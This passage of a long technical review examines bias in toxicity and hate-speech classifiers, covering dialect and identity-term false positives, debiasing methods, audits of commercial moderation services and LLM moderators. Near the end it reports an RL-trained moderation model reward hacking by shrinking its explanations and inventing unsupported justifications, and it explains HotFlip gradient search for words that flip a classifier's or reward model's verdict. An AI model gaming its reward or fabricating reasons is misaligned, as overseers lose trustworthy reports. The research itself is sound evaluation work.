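I think the objection holds for comments that remain ambiguous after a careful reading. For those, the base rate is legitimate evidence, and a model trained on artificially balanced data may underestimate the risk. The harm from a biased score also depends on how the score is used, as Dixon and colleagues note. If a site deletes high-scoring comments, people who write the word "gay" are more likely to have their comments deleted. If moderators review high-scoring comments first and nothing appears before review, those people's comments may be published sooner.

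### Dialect and the raters' labels

The objection depends on the labels being correct. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives reasons to doubt them for African-American English, a dialect often used on social media to signal a cultural identity. Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in that dialect, at 95%. Neither sentence contains an identity term, so a list like Jigsaw's would not cover this case.

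Sap and colleagues used two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect with an existing model that other researchers had built from 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data. In the first collection, the probability that a tweet was in African-American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". In the second, the correlation with "abusive" was 0.36. They then trained a neural network on each collection and measured false positive rates by dialect:

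| Training collection and label | African-American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first network's accuracy was higher on African-American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%), so comparing only accuracy would suggest that it favoured African-American English. The accuracy was probably higher because most of the African-American English tweets in that collection were labelled "offensive", which left few harmless ones to get wrong. The table may also understate the problem, because the network was scored against the raters' labels. If raters wrongly called a harmless tweet offensive and the network agreed, the tweet counted as a success.

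The disparity also appeared in tweets from outside the training collections. The networks were more than twice as likely to label a tweet offensive or abusive if it was in African-American English, and the first network was about 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author had identified as African American in a survey. These comparisons assume that the groups' tweets are equally toxic on average, which Sap and colleagues did not test. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on five collections of tweets.

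Knowing a tweet's likely dialect can change how raters label it. Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five ratings per tweet in each. One group saw only the text, a second also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. Raters judged that an African-American English tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings with text alone, 33.1% with dialect information, and 30.1% with the race instructions. They found such tweets personally offensive in 26.9% of ratings with text alone and 18.0% with the race instructions, but the smaller drop with dialect information was not statistically significant.

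Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some raters may simply have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three quarters of the raters were white. Still, if labels change by ten points when raters learn one fact about the author, they can't depend on the text alone. Labels also vary with raters' own attitudes. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, cites a 2022 study by Sap and others in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African-American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

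In-group slang causes similar errors. *SLAyiNG* (2025) collected examples of queer slang, all of which its annotators judged harmless. HateBERT, a version of BERT for abusive language, flagged 31.2% of them, and the classifier from Dolma, an open collection of training text for language models, flagged 7.8%. Reclaimed slurs scored highest, but other terms could score just as high, many of them drag slang such as "throw shade".

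### First names in sentiment systems

Sentiment systems also rely on names and gendered words, but less strongly. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, used a public competition in which 50 teams submitted 219 systems. Each system rated the strength of one emotion in a tweet, or its overall sentiment, from 0 to 1. The organisers gave the teams a second test set without saying where it came from, and revealed its purpose only after the competition.

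Kiritchenko and Mohammad's test set contained 8,640 sentences built from eleven templates, such as "The conversation with ... was heartbreaking". The blank held either a phrase like "my mom" or "my dad", or a first name associated with African Americans (Latisha, Darnell) or European Americans (Amanda, Adam). A system that rates only the emotion should give a sentence the same score whichever person it names. For each system, they compared 1,584 pairs of scores for gender and 144 for race, and they used a strict significance threshold because they were running 438 tests.

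More than 75% of the systems consistently gave one group higher scores, and differences by race were more common than differences by gender. The group that received higher scores varied between systems. Of 46 systems that rated anger, 21 gave higher scores to sentences about women, 13 to sentences about men, and 12 showed no significant difference.

The average difference was below 0.03, although it reached 0.34 in some systems. A gap of 0.03 would rarely change the classification of a single review, but it could distort a comparison of averages over thousands of texts. Many of the systems used word vectors or emotion dictionaries built from other text, so the bias may not have come from the competition's training tweets.

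### Deleting words, masking words and changing labels

In *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on the Wikipedia comments. Without any remedy, BERT classified practically every template sentence with "gay" or "homosexual" as toxic, so a far more capable architecture than the 2017 network had not solved the problem. Replacing all identity terms in the training data with a blank did not help.

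Panda and colleagues suspect that other words act as proxies. During pretraining, BERT learns to predict missing words from their neighbours, so it already associates "gay" with the words that often appear near it. If those neighbours remain in the toxic training comments, the network can learn to associate them with toxicity, and then do the same with "gay" when the word appears later.

They therefore blanked out the proxies as well. To find them, they scored each word $w$ by how much more often it occurs with an identity term $a$ than chance would predict:

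$$\text{nPMI}(w, a) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(w,a)}{p(w)\,p(a)}}{-\log p(w,a)}$$

The score is 0 for words that occur independently and 1 for words that always occur together. They blanked out any word in the training data that scored above a chosen limit with any identity term, a method they call word dropout.

| Words blanked out in training | Average false positive rate, template sentences | Average false positive rate, real comments |
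|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 3.6% |
| Identity terms | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| A random 30% of words | 7.7% | 4.9% |
| Identity terms and proxies | 1.8% | 1.7% |

For "homosexual", the false positive rate on template sentences fell from nearly 100% to about 30%. For "gay", the paper gives the reduced rate as 38% in one place and 18% in another, but even 38% is a reduction of more than 60%.

The method slightly lowered average accuracy on real comments with identity terms, from 90.7% to 89.8%, even though false positives halved. The network must therefore have missed more of the toxic comments. This is unsurprising, since the words most associated with "gay" include slurs, "sucks" and "die", which are real evidence of abuse in many comments.

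Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tested general debiasing methods that had worked on tasks such as sentence entailment. One method trains two models together, the first on only the suspect feature, such as a count of listed words, and the second on the whole text. Because the first model already accounts for what the feature predicts, the second gains less from learning it. Developers then keep only the second model. Another method trains on the third of the data that is hardest for a model to classify, on the theory that a shortcut can solve the easy examples.

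The table gives RoBERTa's false positive rates on three kinds of tweet. A dash means Zhou and colleagues did not report the figure.

| Training method | Tweets naming a minority | Tweets with swear words | African-American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.2% | 64.7% | 16.8% |
| Two models, against listed words | 11.2% | 44.6% | – |
| Two models, against dialect | – | – | 16.1% |
| Hardest third of the data | 6.3% | 62.0% | 13.7% |
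| Corrected labels | – | – | 12.7% |

No method worked in every test. Training two models against the listed words reduced false positives on swearing but not on tweets that name a minority, and it lowered overall accuracy from 94.2% to 90.4%. Training on the hardest third did not lower accuracy and reduced false positives on tweets that name a minority, but it barely helped with swearing. It also did not help in a test on tweets by authors of known race. The ordinary model flagged African American authors 1.74 times as often as white authors, and after training on the hardest third the ratio was 1.84.

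The last row shows the result of changing the labels instead of the training method. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3, a language model, rewrite African-American English tweets in white-aligned English. If a classifier labeled the rewritten version non-toxic, they changed the original's label from toxic to non-toxic, which affected 954 of 8,260 tweets. Relabeling gave the lowest false positive rate for the dialect and reduced the ratio between authors to 1.53.

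They present this only as a demonstration. When three of them checked 50 of the new labels, they agreed with 84% on average, and they warn that GPT-3's training data probably contained little African-American English. Still, a crude correction of 12% of the toxic labels in the dialect reduced bias more than any of the debiasing methods. Those methods assume that the labels are right and that the model relies on a shortcut to predict them. But some of the dialect labels are wrong, so a model that reproduces them perfectly will still be biased.

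### Prompted language models

Sites can also use a large language model instead of a trained classifier. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four such models in September 2026, including DeepSeek Flash and Hy4 Preview. They took 421 templates from HateCheck, a public test suite for hate speech detection, and filled each with the names of the same seven groups.

The old pattern of false positives had largely gone, and the models flagged neutral mentions of each group at nearly the same rate. The differences in the full test suite came from reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes for only some groups. But Hy4 still missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. The other two models had smaller gaps or none.

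The models' explanations also differed by group. A model would describe a sentence containing "women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but the same sentence with "trans people like you" as an attack on a group. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not eliminate the gap. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict, so I put more weight on the error rates. They show that changing only the identity term still changes the verdict, though only in 10.5% of the hateful templates for Hy4 and under 1% for the most consistent model.

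### Scores that are wrong with high confidence

Many sites act automatically only when a classifier is confident and send the remaining comments to a moderator. This works only if the classifier's confidence is equally reliable for every group. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, tested this with DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, on 200,000 items from Civil Comments.

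A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Calibration error is the average difference between the mean predicted probability and the observed frequency across bins of predictions with similar probabilities, with larger bins given more weight. With ordinary training, this error was only 0.013 overall. For comments that mention an identity group, it was higher than for other comments by between 0.029 (women) and 0.134 (Jewish people).

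Some of that gap is probably noise. The test set had only 83 comments mentioning Jewish people, and with these divided into 15 bins, chance alone produces sizeable differences between predicted and observed frequencies. The comparison between training methods is more reliable because it uses the same comments each time.

Surana compared ordinary training with two remedies, reweighting and group DRO (distributionally robust optimization). Reweighting makes rare combinations of group and label count for more in training. Group DRO repeatedly shifts weight towards the group with the highest current loss.

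| Measure | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSN AUC, comments mentioning gay or lesbian people | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| BPSN AUC, comments mentioning white people | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| BNSP AUC, comments mentioning white people | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Extra calibration error, comments mentioning white people | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
| Calibration error, comments mentioning no group | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |

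Both remedies improved the ranking of harmless comments about a group but worsened the ranking of abuse that mentions the group. Reweighting roughly tripled the extra calibration error for comments mentioning white people. Group DRO removed the difference between groups mainly by making the probabilities unreliable for all of them. Both remedies also gave scores above 0.99 to between 1.5% and 4.3% of harmless comments mentioning white, Muslim, or gay or lesbian people, while ordinary training gave none of these comments such a high score.

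Surana then let the model abstain on its least confident predictions. With ordinary training, setting aside 30% of the comments reduced the error rate on the rest from 5.35% to 0.75%. But for comments mentioning white people, the error rate stayed at 14% or more with all three training methods, no matter how many comments the model set aside. With Group DRO, abstaining raised the overall error rate.

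This evidence comes from one small model in one preprint, and some of the labels are debatable. One comment labeled harmless refers to "Nazi scum", which is arguably rude enough to meet Perspective's definition of toxicity. Other errors are clearer. "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks" scored 0.68 with ordinary training, low enough that a cautious site might have sent it to a moderator, and 0.99 after reweighting.

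## An audit of five commercial moderation services

An overall accuracy figure doesn't show which kinds of sentence a classifier gets wrong. To find out, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, borrowed a method from software engineering, where testers check one function of a program at a time. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate, and wrote 29 tests. Eighteen contain hateful sentences, such as threats and slurs. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones. For example, "I love immigrants" differs by one word from "I hate immigrants".

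Röttger and colleagues made most of the sentences by filling templates with the names of seven groups. Five annotators checked each sentence, and at least four agreed with the intended label for each of the final 3,728. Disputes over labels, which complicate the evidence on dialect, therefore matter little here.

The table shows the share of sentences that three classifiers got right. Perspective was tested in December 2020, using its "identity attack" score with a threshold of 0.5. The other two are BERT models, one trained on about 25,000 tweets and the other on about 100,000.

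| Type of sentence | Example | Correct label | Perspective | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with a negation | "... lives do not matter" | hateful | 96.4% | 85.0% | 60.7% |
| Negated hate | "No ... deserves to die" | harmless | 3.8% | 12.8% | 12.0% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | "Statements like '... are scum' are deeply hurtful" | harmless | 15.6% | 26.6% | 32.9% |
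| Counter-speech that refers to hate | "You have to stop calling ... disgusting" | harmless | 18.4% | 29.1% | 29.8% |
| Slur used as an insult | "You are just a ... to me" | hateful | 66.0% | 60.4% | 41.0% |
| Reclaimed slur | a speaker proudly using the slur of themselves | harmless | 28.4% | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| Neutral mention of a group | "I live with two ..." | harmless | 84.1% | 20.6% | 58.7% |

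Perspective scored 96.4% on hateful sentences with a negation and 3.8% on negated hate. This is close to the 100% and 0% that a classifier would get by labeling every sentence with a negation and a group's name hateful, so the 96.4% is not good evidence that Perspective processed the grammar correctly.

The results for reclaimed slurs depended almost entirely on the word. Perspective flagged all 19 reclaimed uses of the n-word and all 32 uses of two forms of a slur for gay men, but passed 11 of 15 uses of "bitch". SiftNinja, another commercial service tested, caught only 9% of all hateful sentences but flagged 81.5% of the reclaimed slurs, roughly as one would expect from a list of forbidden words.

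Perspective correctly classified 100% of the hateful sentences with profanity and 98% of the harmless ones, so Röttger and colleagues think the models can tell different uses of a swear word apart. But the hateful sentences name a group ("These ... should shut the f*ck up"), while the harmless examples in the paper do not, so a classifier could pass both tests by checking for a swear word together with a group's name.

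These tests can reveal specific weaknesses, but passing them doesn't show that a classifier has no others. The test sentences are also short, averaging under nine words, and all in English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten other languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

### Five services on four data sets

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest independent test of these services. Between March and August 2024, the researchers used black-box access to send over five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective. They repeated their first two experiments in the summer and got consistent results.

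Hartmann and colleagues used four data sets, which differ in how openly the texts express hate. ToxiGen contains largely machine-written statements about groups, most of them without slurs. SBIC, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, focuses on implied stereotypes in real posts. HateXplain consists of short, often explicit posts, and Civil Comments consists of longer reader comments. The services define harm differently, so they chose the categories that best matched each data set and used the highest score among them.

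In each cell, the first figure is the false positive rate and the second is the false negative rate.

| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | HateXplain | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% / 51.9% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 7.5% / 8.1% |
| Google | 39.1% / 35.5% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 58.4% / 1.8% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% / 63.9% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 20.4% / 28.1% |
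| OpenAI | 5.6% / 33.2% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 17.1% / 25.6% |
| Perspective | 1.2% / 75.4% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 3.3% / 20.9% |

On ToxiGen, where hateful texts rarely contain an obvious insult, Perspective flagged almost none of the harmless texts but missed three quarters of the hateful ones. On HateXplain, every service flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts. A classifier that relies on explicit words would produce both results, because it would miss hate that lacks those words and flag harmless posts that contain them.

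OpenAI's false negative rate on ToxiGen, the share of implicit hate it missed, is probably higher than the table shows. The listed error rates would give an accuracy of 80.6% on balanced data, but the paper reports 70.3%. That accuracy and the reported F1 both fit a false negative rate of about 54%.

Perspective's misses depend partly on the chosen threshold. Its AUC on ToxiGen was 82.9%, so it usually ranked a hateful text above a harmless one, even when both scored too low to be flagged. Its AUC on Civil Comments was much higher, at 97.2%, but Perspective's developer, Jigsaw, published that data set, so it may resemble Perspective's training data.

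Changing the threshold would not help Google classify texts about Jews. The audit included 400 such texts from ToxiGen, half of them hateful. Google flagged 385, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Its AUC for the group was 49%, about what random scores would give. Hartmann and colleagues calculated this AUC on a set in which half of the texts concerned the group and the other half came from the whole data set. For texts about disability, Google's AUC was 41%.

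### Swapping one group for another

Error rates can differ between groups even if the service treats them all alike. If the harmless texts about one group happen to be more ambiguous, a fair classifier will make more mistakes on them. In their second experiment, Hartmann and colleagues therefore changed only the identity term and kept the rest of the sentence. They calculated a measure called counterfactual token fairness, which is the difference between the two scores:

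$$CTF = s(x_{\text{dominant}}) - s(x_{\text{minority}})$$

Here $s$ is the service's score, $x_{\text{minority}}$ is a sentence with a minority's name, and $x_{\text{dominant}}$ is the same sentence with the name of a dominant group. A negative value means the sentence scores higher with the minority's name. Averaged over the services, "Being Jewish is fun" scored 0.40 and "Being Christian is fun" 0.36, a difference of −0.04. "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21 and "Being white is fun" 0.33, a difference of 0.12.

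The audit used 34 pairs of terms in 25,738 sentence pairs built from Jigsaw's 2017 templates and another 9,190 from HateXplain. The mean difference for "gay" was −0.24, compared with −0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". A difference that large is enough to move a sentence's score from 0.30 to 0.54, past a threshold of 0.5. Seven years earlier, Jigsaw had traced this kind of bias to the training data.

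The pattern varied among minorities. Terms for Latin Americans mostly scored lower than "white", and the bias against terms for women and Black people was small. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few hateful examples about Latin American and Asian people, which would also make the services more likely to miss hate against those groups. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall. Amazon's showed the most, mainly against terms for Muslims and Jews in harmless text, but that bias vanished in hateful text. When the rest of a sentence already pushes the score close to 1, the group's name can hardly raise it further.

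Google's small difference for "Muslim" is surprising, given how often it flagged harmless text. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that other words, such as "Islam", may have caused those errors. Or both versions of the sentence may have scored high. Counterfactual token fairness measures only the difference between them, so a classifier that raises its score equally for "Muslim" and "Christian" gets a zero, the best possible result. "Hindu", "Mormon" and "Christians" were among the words that contributed most to Google's false positives, which fits a general sensitivity to religion.

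### Dividing a score among words

Hartmann and colleagues found those words using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the words of a text and the result is its score. The method masks words and measures how much the score rises when each one reappears. Since that rise depends on which other words are already visible, the method averages it over every order in which the words could reappear.

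Two words have only two possible orders. Suppose a classifier gives these invented scores to the phrase "gay neighbours":

| Visible words | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| "gay" | 0.50 |
| "neighbours" | 0.12 |
| "gay neighbours" | 0.60 |

If "gay" is added first, it raises the score by 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. If it is added second, it raises the score by 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.44. The same calculation for "neighbours" gives 0.02 and 0.10, with an average of 0.06. The two values sum to 0.50, the difference between the scores of the full phrase and the empty one.

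For a text with $n$ words, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all the words, $f(S)$ is the score when only the words in $S$ are visible, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those words come before word $i$. A text of 20 words has over a million masked versions, so software usually estimates the values from a smaller number. Even so, this experiment took more than a million queries, and Perspective and Microsoft each needed two weeks of continuous requests.

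The five words that contributed most to OpenAI's false positives on ToxiGen were "gay", "kill", "Chinese", "Muslim" and "Christians". For Google, 26 of the top 50 words were identity terms. In the hateful texts that the services missed, words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the score, much as "love" had done in the 2018 attack on Perspective.

These rankings have a selection problem because Hartmann and colleagues, to save queries, analysed only the misclassified texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain. ToxiGen consists of statements about groups, so identity terms had many chances to appear in the list. The values show that the terms raised the scores in the misclassified texts, which agrees with the swapping experiment, but not how often the terms raise a score without causing an error.

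### Reading the errors by hand

Two of the researchers then read a random 5% of the errors, 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives, and sorted them by apparent cause, using the Shapley values as a guide. Their agreement was moderate to substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61 for false positives and 0.59 for false negatives, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The table gives the share of each service's false positives in each category.

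| Apparent cause of the false positive | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity term in an otherwise neutral sentence | 20% | 15% | 18% | 27% | 6% |
| Descriptive statement | 16% | 12% | 35% | 9% | 16% |
| Slur | 16% | 13% | 5% | 16% | 23% |
| Counter-speech | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 9% |
| Reclaimed language | 6% | 10% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Dialect | 7% | 7% | 1% | 6% | 5% |
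| Negation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Coders judged the text hateful after all | 3% | 10% | 3% | 2% | 13% |

The next table does the same for the hateful texts that each service missed.

| Apparent cause of the miss | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit hate | 23% | 19% | 24% | 28% | 24% |
| Descriptive statement | 21% | 15% | 19% | 22% | 20% |
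| Unfamiliar name for the target group | 15% | 12% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| Positive word | 4% | 6% | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Negation | 4% | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Misspelling | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Coders judged the text harmless after all | 12% | 12% | 11% | 7% | 11% |

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services rely heavily on identity terms. The hand-coded errors support this most strongly for Microsoft, where a lone identity term was the most common cause of false positives, and less strongly for Amazon, OpenAI and Google. Such terms explain only 6% of Perspective's false positives, which suggests that Jigsaw's work on neutral mentions had some effect.

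Perspective's 6% also depends on which dataset its errors came from. It flagged 42.3% of harmless posts in HateXplain but only 1.2% of harmless texts in ToxiGen, so almost all of its false positives came from HateXplain. Slurs and swearing are common there, and short neutral statements about a group are presumably rarer. The 6% therefore doesn't rule out a remaining bias against identity terms, although the 1.2% on ToxiGen suggests that any remaining bias is small at a threshold of 0.5.

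Negation and misspelling caused few errors, although the 2017 and 2018 experiments had suggested they were the main weaknesses. A category's share of the errors depends on how often the service fails on such texts and how many of them the data contains. Perspective got 96% of HateCheck's negated hate wrong, but sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die" may be too rare in these data sets to add many errors. Misspellings may also be too rare, because a language model wrote ToxiGen's sentences and is unlikely to produce the misspellings people use to get past filters.

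The coders were unsure about another 12% to 18% of the misses. If these are added to the texts they judged harmless, 19% to 30% of each service's supposed misses are not clear errors. Perspective's 75.4% on ToxiGen is therefore probably somewhat too high, but far more of its misses would have to be mislabelled to change the conclusion that it struggles with implicit hate.

### Language models as moderators

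With Perspective closing, sites may turn to language models, either guard models trained to flag unsafe text or general-purpose models given a moderation prompt. In a September 2026 test, general-purpose models flagged neutral mentions of different groups at nearly the same rate. This result doesn't show that the rate is low, or that the models handle implicit hate and reclaimed slurs well.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gave six open general-purpose models and four guard models the same items from seven public benchmarks. The ToxiGen portion had 100 harmless and 100 hateful statements, labelled by people. The general-purpose models differed enormously:

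| Model | Harmless ToxiGen texts flagged | Hateful ToxiGen texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B | 61% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 28% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1% | 72% |

Llama and Mistral flagged a sentence by someone who had found coming out to their parents hard but freeing. OLMo did not flag "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur. Both errors resemble those of older classifiers.

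The false positives don't necessarily have the same cause. Llama also flagged every harmless item in a benchmark of everyday moral judgments, where toxicity plays no role, so its 94% on ToxiGen can't be due to identity terms alone. Hu's prompt offered two answers, (A) to flag the text and (B) to pass it. When Hu swapped the letters, Llama's false positive rate on the moral judgments fell from 100% to 42%, while OLMo's rose from 3% to 73%. A preference for one answer letter is also a shortcut, but it doesn't depend on the words in the text.

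Over six benchmarks, the guard models wrongly flagged an average of 3.8% to 18.7% of harmless text, compared with 32.9% for the general-purpose models. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma missed many more harmful items, 34.5% and 50.2% respectively. ShieldGemma's written policy covers only four types of harm, which explains part of its miss rate. WildGuard had the best balance, with 13.1% false positives and 10.9% misses, although its training data overlaps with one of the benchmarks.

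All six general-purpose models are much smaller than today's leading systems. Results from a version of Llama that reasons before it answers suggest that some of the problem can be corrected. Across all seven benchmarks, it flagged 16.5% of harmless items, down from 84.8%, but missed 20.8% of harmful ones, up from 7.7%. GPT-5.4-mini, a newer commercial model, flagged 9.7% of harmless items and missed 19.4% of harmful ones.

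### Reclaimed slurs again

A system whose errors are balanced on average can still fail completely on one kind of text. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested WildGuard and seven other systems on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had annotated each post, and a majority considered the slur reclaimed in about 59% of the posts. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one, so its verdicts gave almost no information about how the writer used the word.

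Chance and Chang also tested three other moderation systems, from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o. Every system had low agreement with the annotators' majority, with a kappa between −0.10 and 0.30. For posts with the n-word, nearly every system did worse than chance. Systems built for moderation did not consistently beat general-purpose ones.

WildGuard's developers designed it to check requests to chatbots, so ordinary posts are outside its intended use. The annotators had to assume that the writer belonged to the group, but the basic prompt didn't tell the general-purpose models this. A post of a few words often doesn't show whether its writer belongs to the group, and a cautious moderator who doesn't know might reasonably flag the slur.

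Chance and Chang tested a second prompt that supplied this assumption and defined reclaimed and derogatory use. It improved F1 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and both the OpenAI and Google moderation systems, but lowered it for two other models. For ShieldGemma, the Google system, F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when a sentence permitting reclaimed language was added to its policy. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang attribute the improvement to this general fall. The larger drop for reclaimed uses may mean that ShieldGemma also became slightly better at telling the two apart, but the added sentence made it more likely to miss real abuse.

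The definitions had a clearer effect on the models' explanations than on their labels. "Reclamatory", a word that appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. Models repeated the vocabulary of the definitions whichever label they assigned, so a well-phrased explanation is weak evidence that a model applied the definition correctly.

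Some biases may be tied to topics rather than individual words. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) compares the topics of scenarios written by language models with the topics on which the models wrongly report toxicity. Political themes had the strongest association with false positives, and GPT-4 Turbo showed stronger stereotypes than less advanced models. Swapping one group's name for another in a sentence will not reveal a bias tied to its topic, because the topic stays the same.

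### Rewarding only the correct label

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a language model to moderate content. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports doing this at Meta for three kinds of policy violation. The model read a policy and some content, wrote out its reasoning, and gave a verdict. In the simplest version, the reward depended only on whether the verdict matched the correct label.

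During training, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, until little was left besides "True" or "False". A correct label earned the same reward with or without a careful argument, so the reward did nothing to keep explanations long, but that alone doesn't explain why they became shorter. Part of the cause may be a response-length bias in the training method, which Liu and colleagues tried to reduce by adjusting how they normalised rewards.

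They call this reward hacking, meaning that the model raised its reward without learning the intended task. Accuracy also soon stopped improving. But the result doesn't show which features of the content the model used to reach its verdicts, and a short answer may depend on the same features as a long one.

Factual errors in the explanations appeared to become rarer during training, but mostly because the shorter explanations contained fewer statements that could be wrong. When Liu and colleagues first trained the model on example responses, it kept its structured reasoning but more often justified the correct label with plausible, invented arguments that the policy didn't support. They therefore added rewards for format, length and reasoning quality, which a language model graded against a rubric. They report that this made the model's explanations more faithful and consistent.

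## Words found by gradient search that flip a verdict

A researcher with a copy of a classifier can use its gradients to search for the words that change its verdict most. The researcher needs further tests to find out whether the classifier relies on those words in ordinary text.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

A 20-word sentence and a vocabulary of 20,000 words allow about 400,000 single-word swaps. Running the classifier on each one would give the exact effects, but slowly. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) estimates all the effects from one forward and one backward pass through the network.

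Their estimate treats the loss $J$ on the correct label as roughly linear close to the vector $e_a$ of the current word $a$, so replacing $a$ with $b$ gives

$$J(e_b) \approx J(e_a) + (e_b - e_a)^\top \nabla_{e_a} J$$

Ebrahimi and colleagues write this with one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the position of the current word and zeros elsewhere. Swapping $a$ for $b$ subtracts 1 in one position and adds 1 in another, so the estimate becomes

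$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_a}$$

The two forms agree because $\partial J / \partial x_b$ equals $e_b^\top \nabla_{e_a} J$.

In an invented example with two-dimensional vectors, a classifier gives a positive review a 0.80 probability of being positive, so the loss is −ln 0.80, or about 0.22. The review contains the word "the", whose vector is (0.2, 0.1), and the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector is (1.5, −0.5).

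| Replacement | Vector | Difference from "the" | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "zoning" | (0.9, −0.4) | (0.7, −0.5) | 0.7 × 1.5 + (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 1.30 |
| "film" | (0.4, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.20 |
| "comedy" | (−0.5, 0.2) | (−0.7, 0.1) | −0.7 × 1.5 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = −1.10 |

"Zoning" should raise the loss to 1.52, a probability of 0.22, which would flip the verdict to negative. The estimate for "comedy" can't be right, since it would make the loss negative. Real networks are nonlinear, and swapping one word for another is a large change, so a search uses the estimates to pick candidates and then usually runs the classifier on the best ones. The same step works on any differentiable score, including a reward model's.

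Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a network that reads characters and sorts news stories into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto's centenary changed the network's label from World (57% confidence) to Science/Technology (95%). When the attack could change up to 10% of a text's characters, it produced a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence for more than nine in ten stories. Human readers' median accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%.

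Attacking a sentiment classifier that reads whole words was much harder, because replacing a word like "good" with "bad" changes the correct label. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required the new word to have a similar vector and the same part of speech. With at most two swaps, only 41 attacks succeeded, or 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had labeled correctly. In one, replacing "good" with "terrific" changed the classification from negative to positive for a review beginning "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse". The stronger praise for the title outweighed the criticism of the film, much as it would in a classifier that adds up word weights.

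### Three words that work on any review

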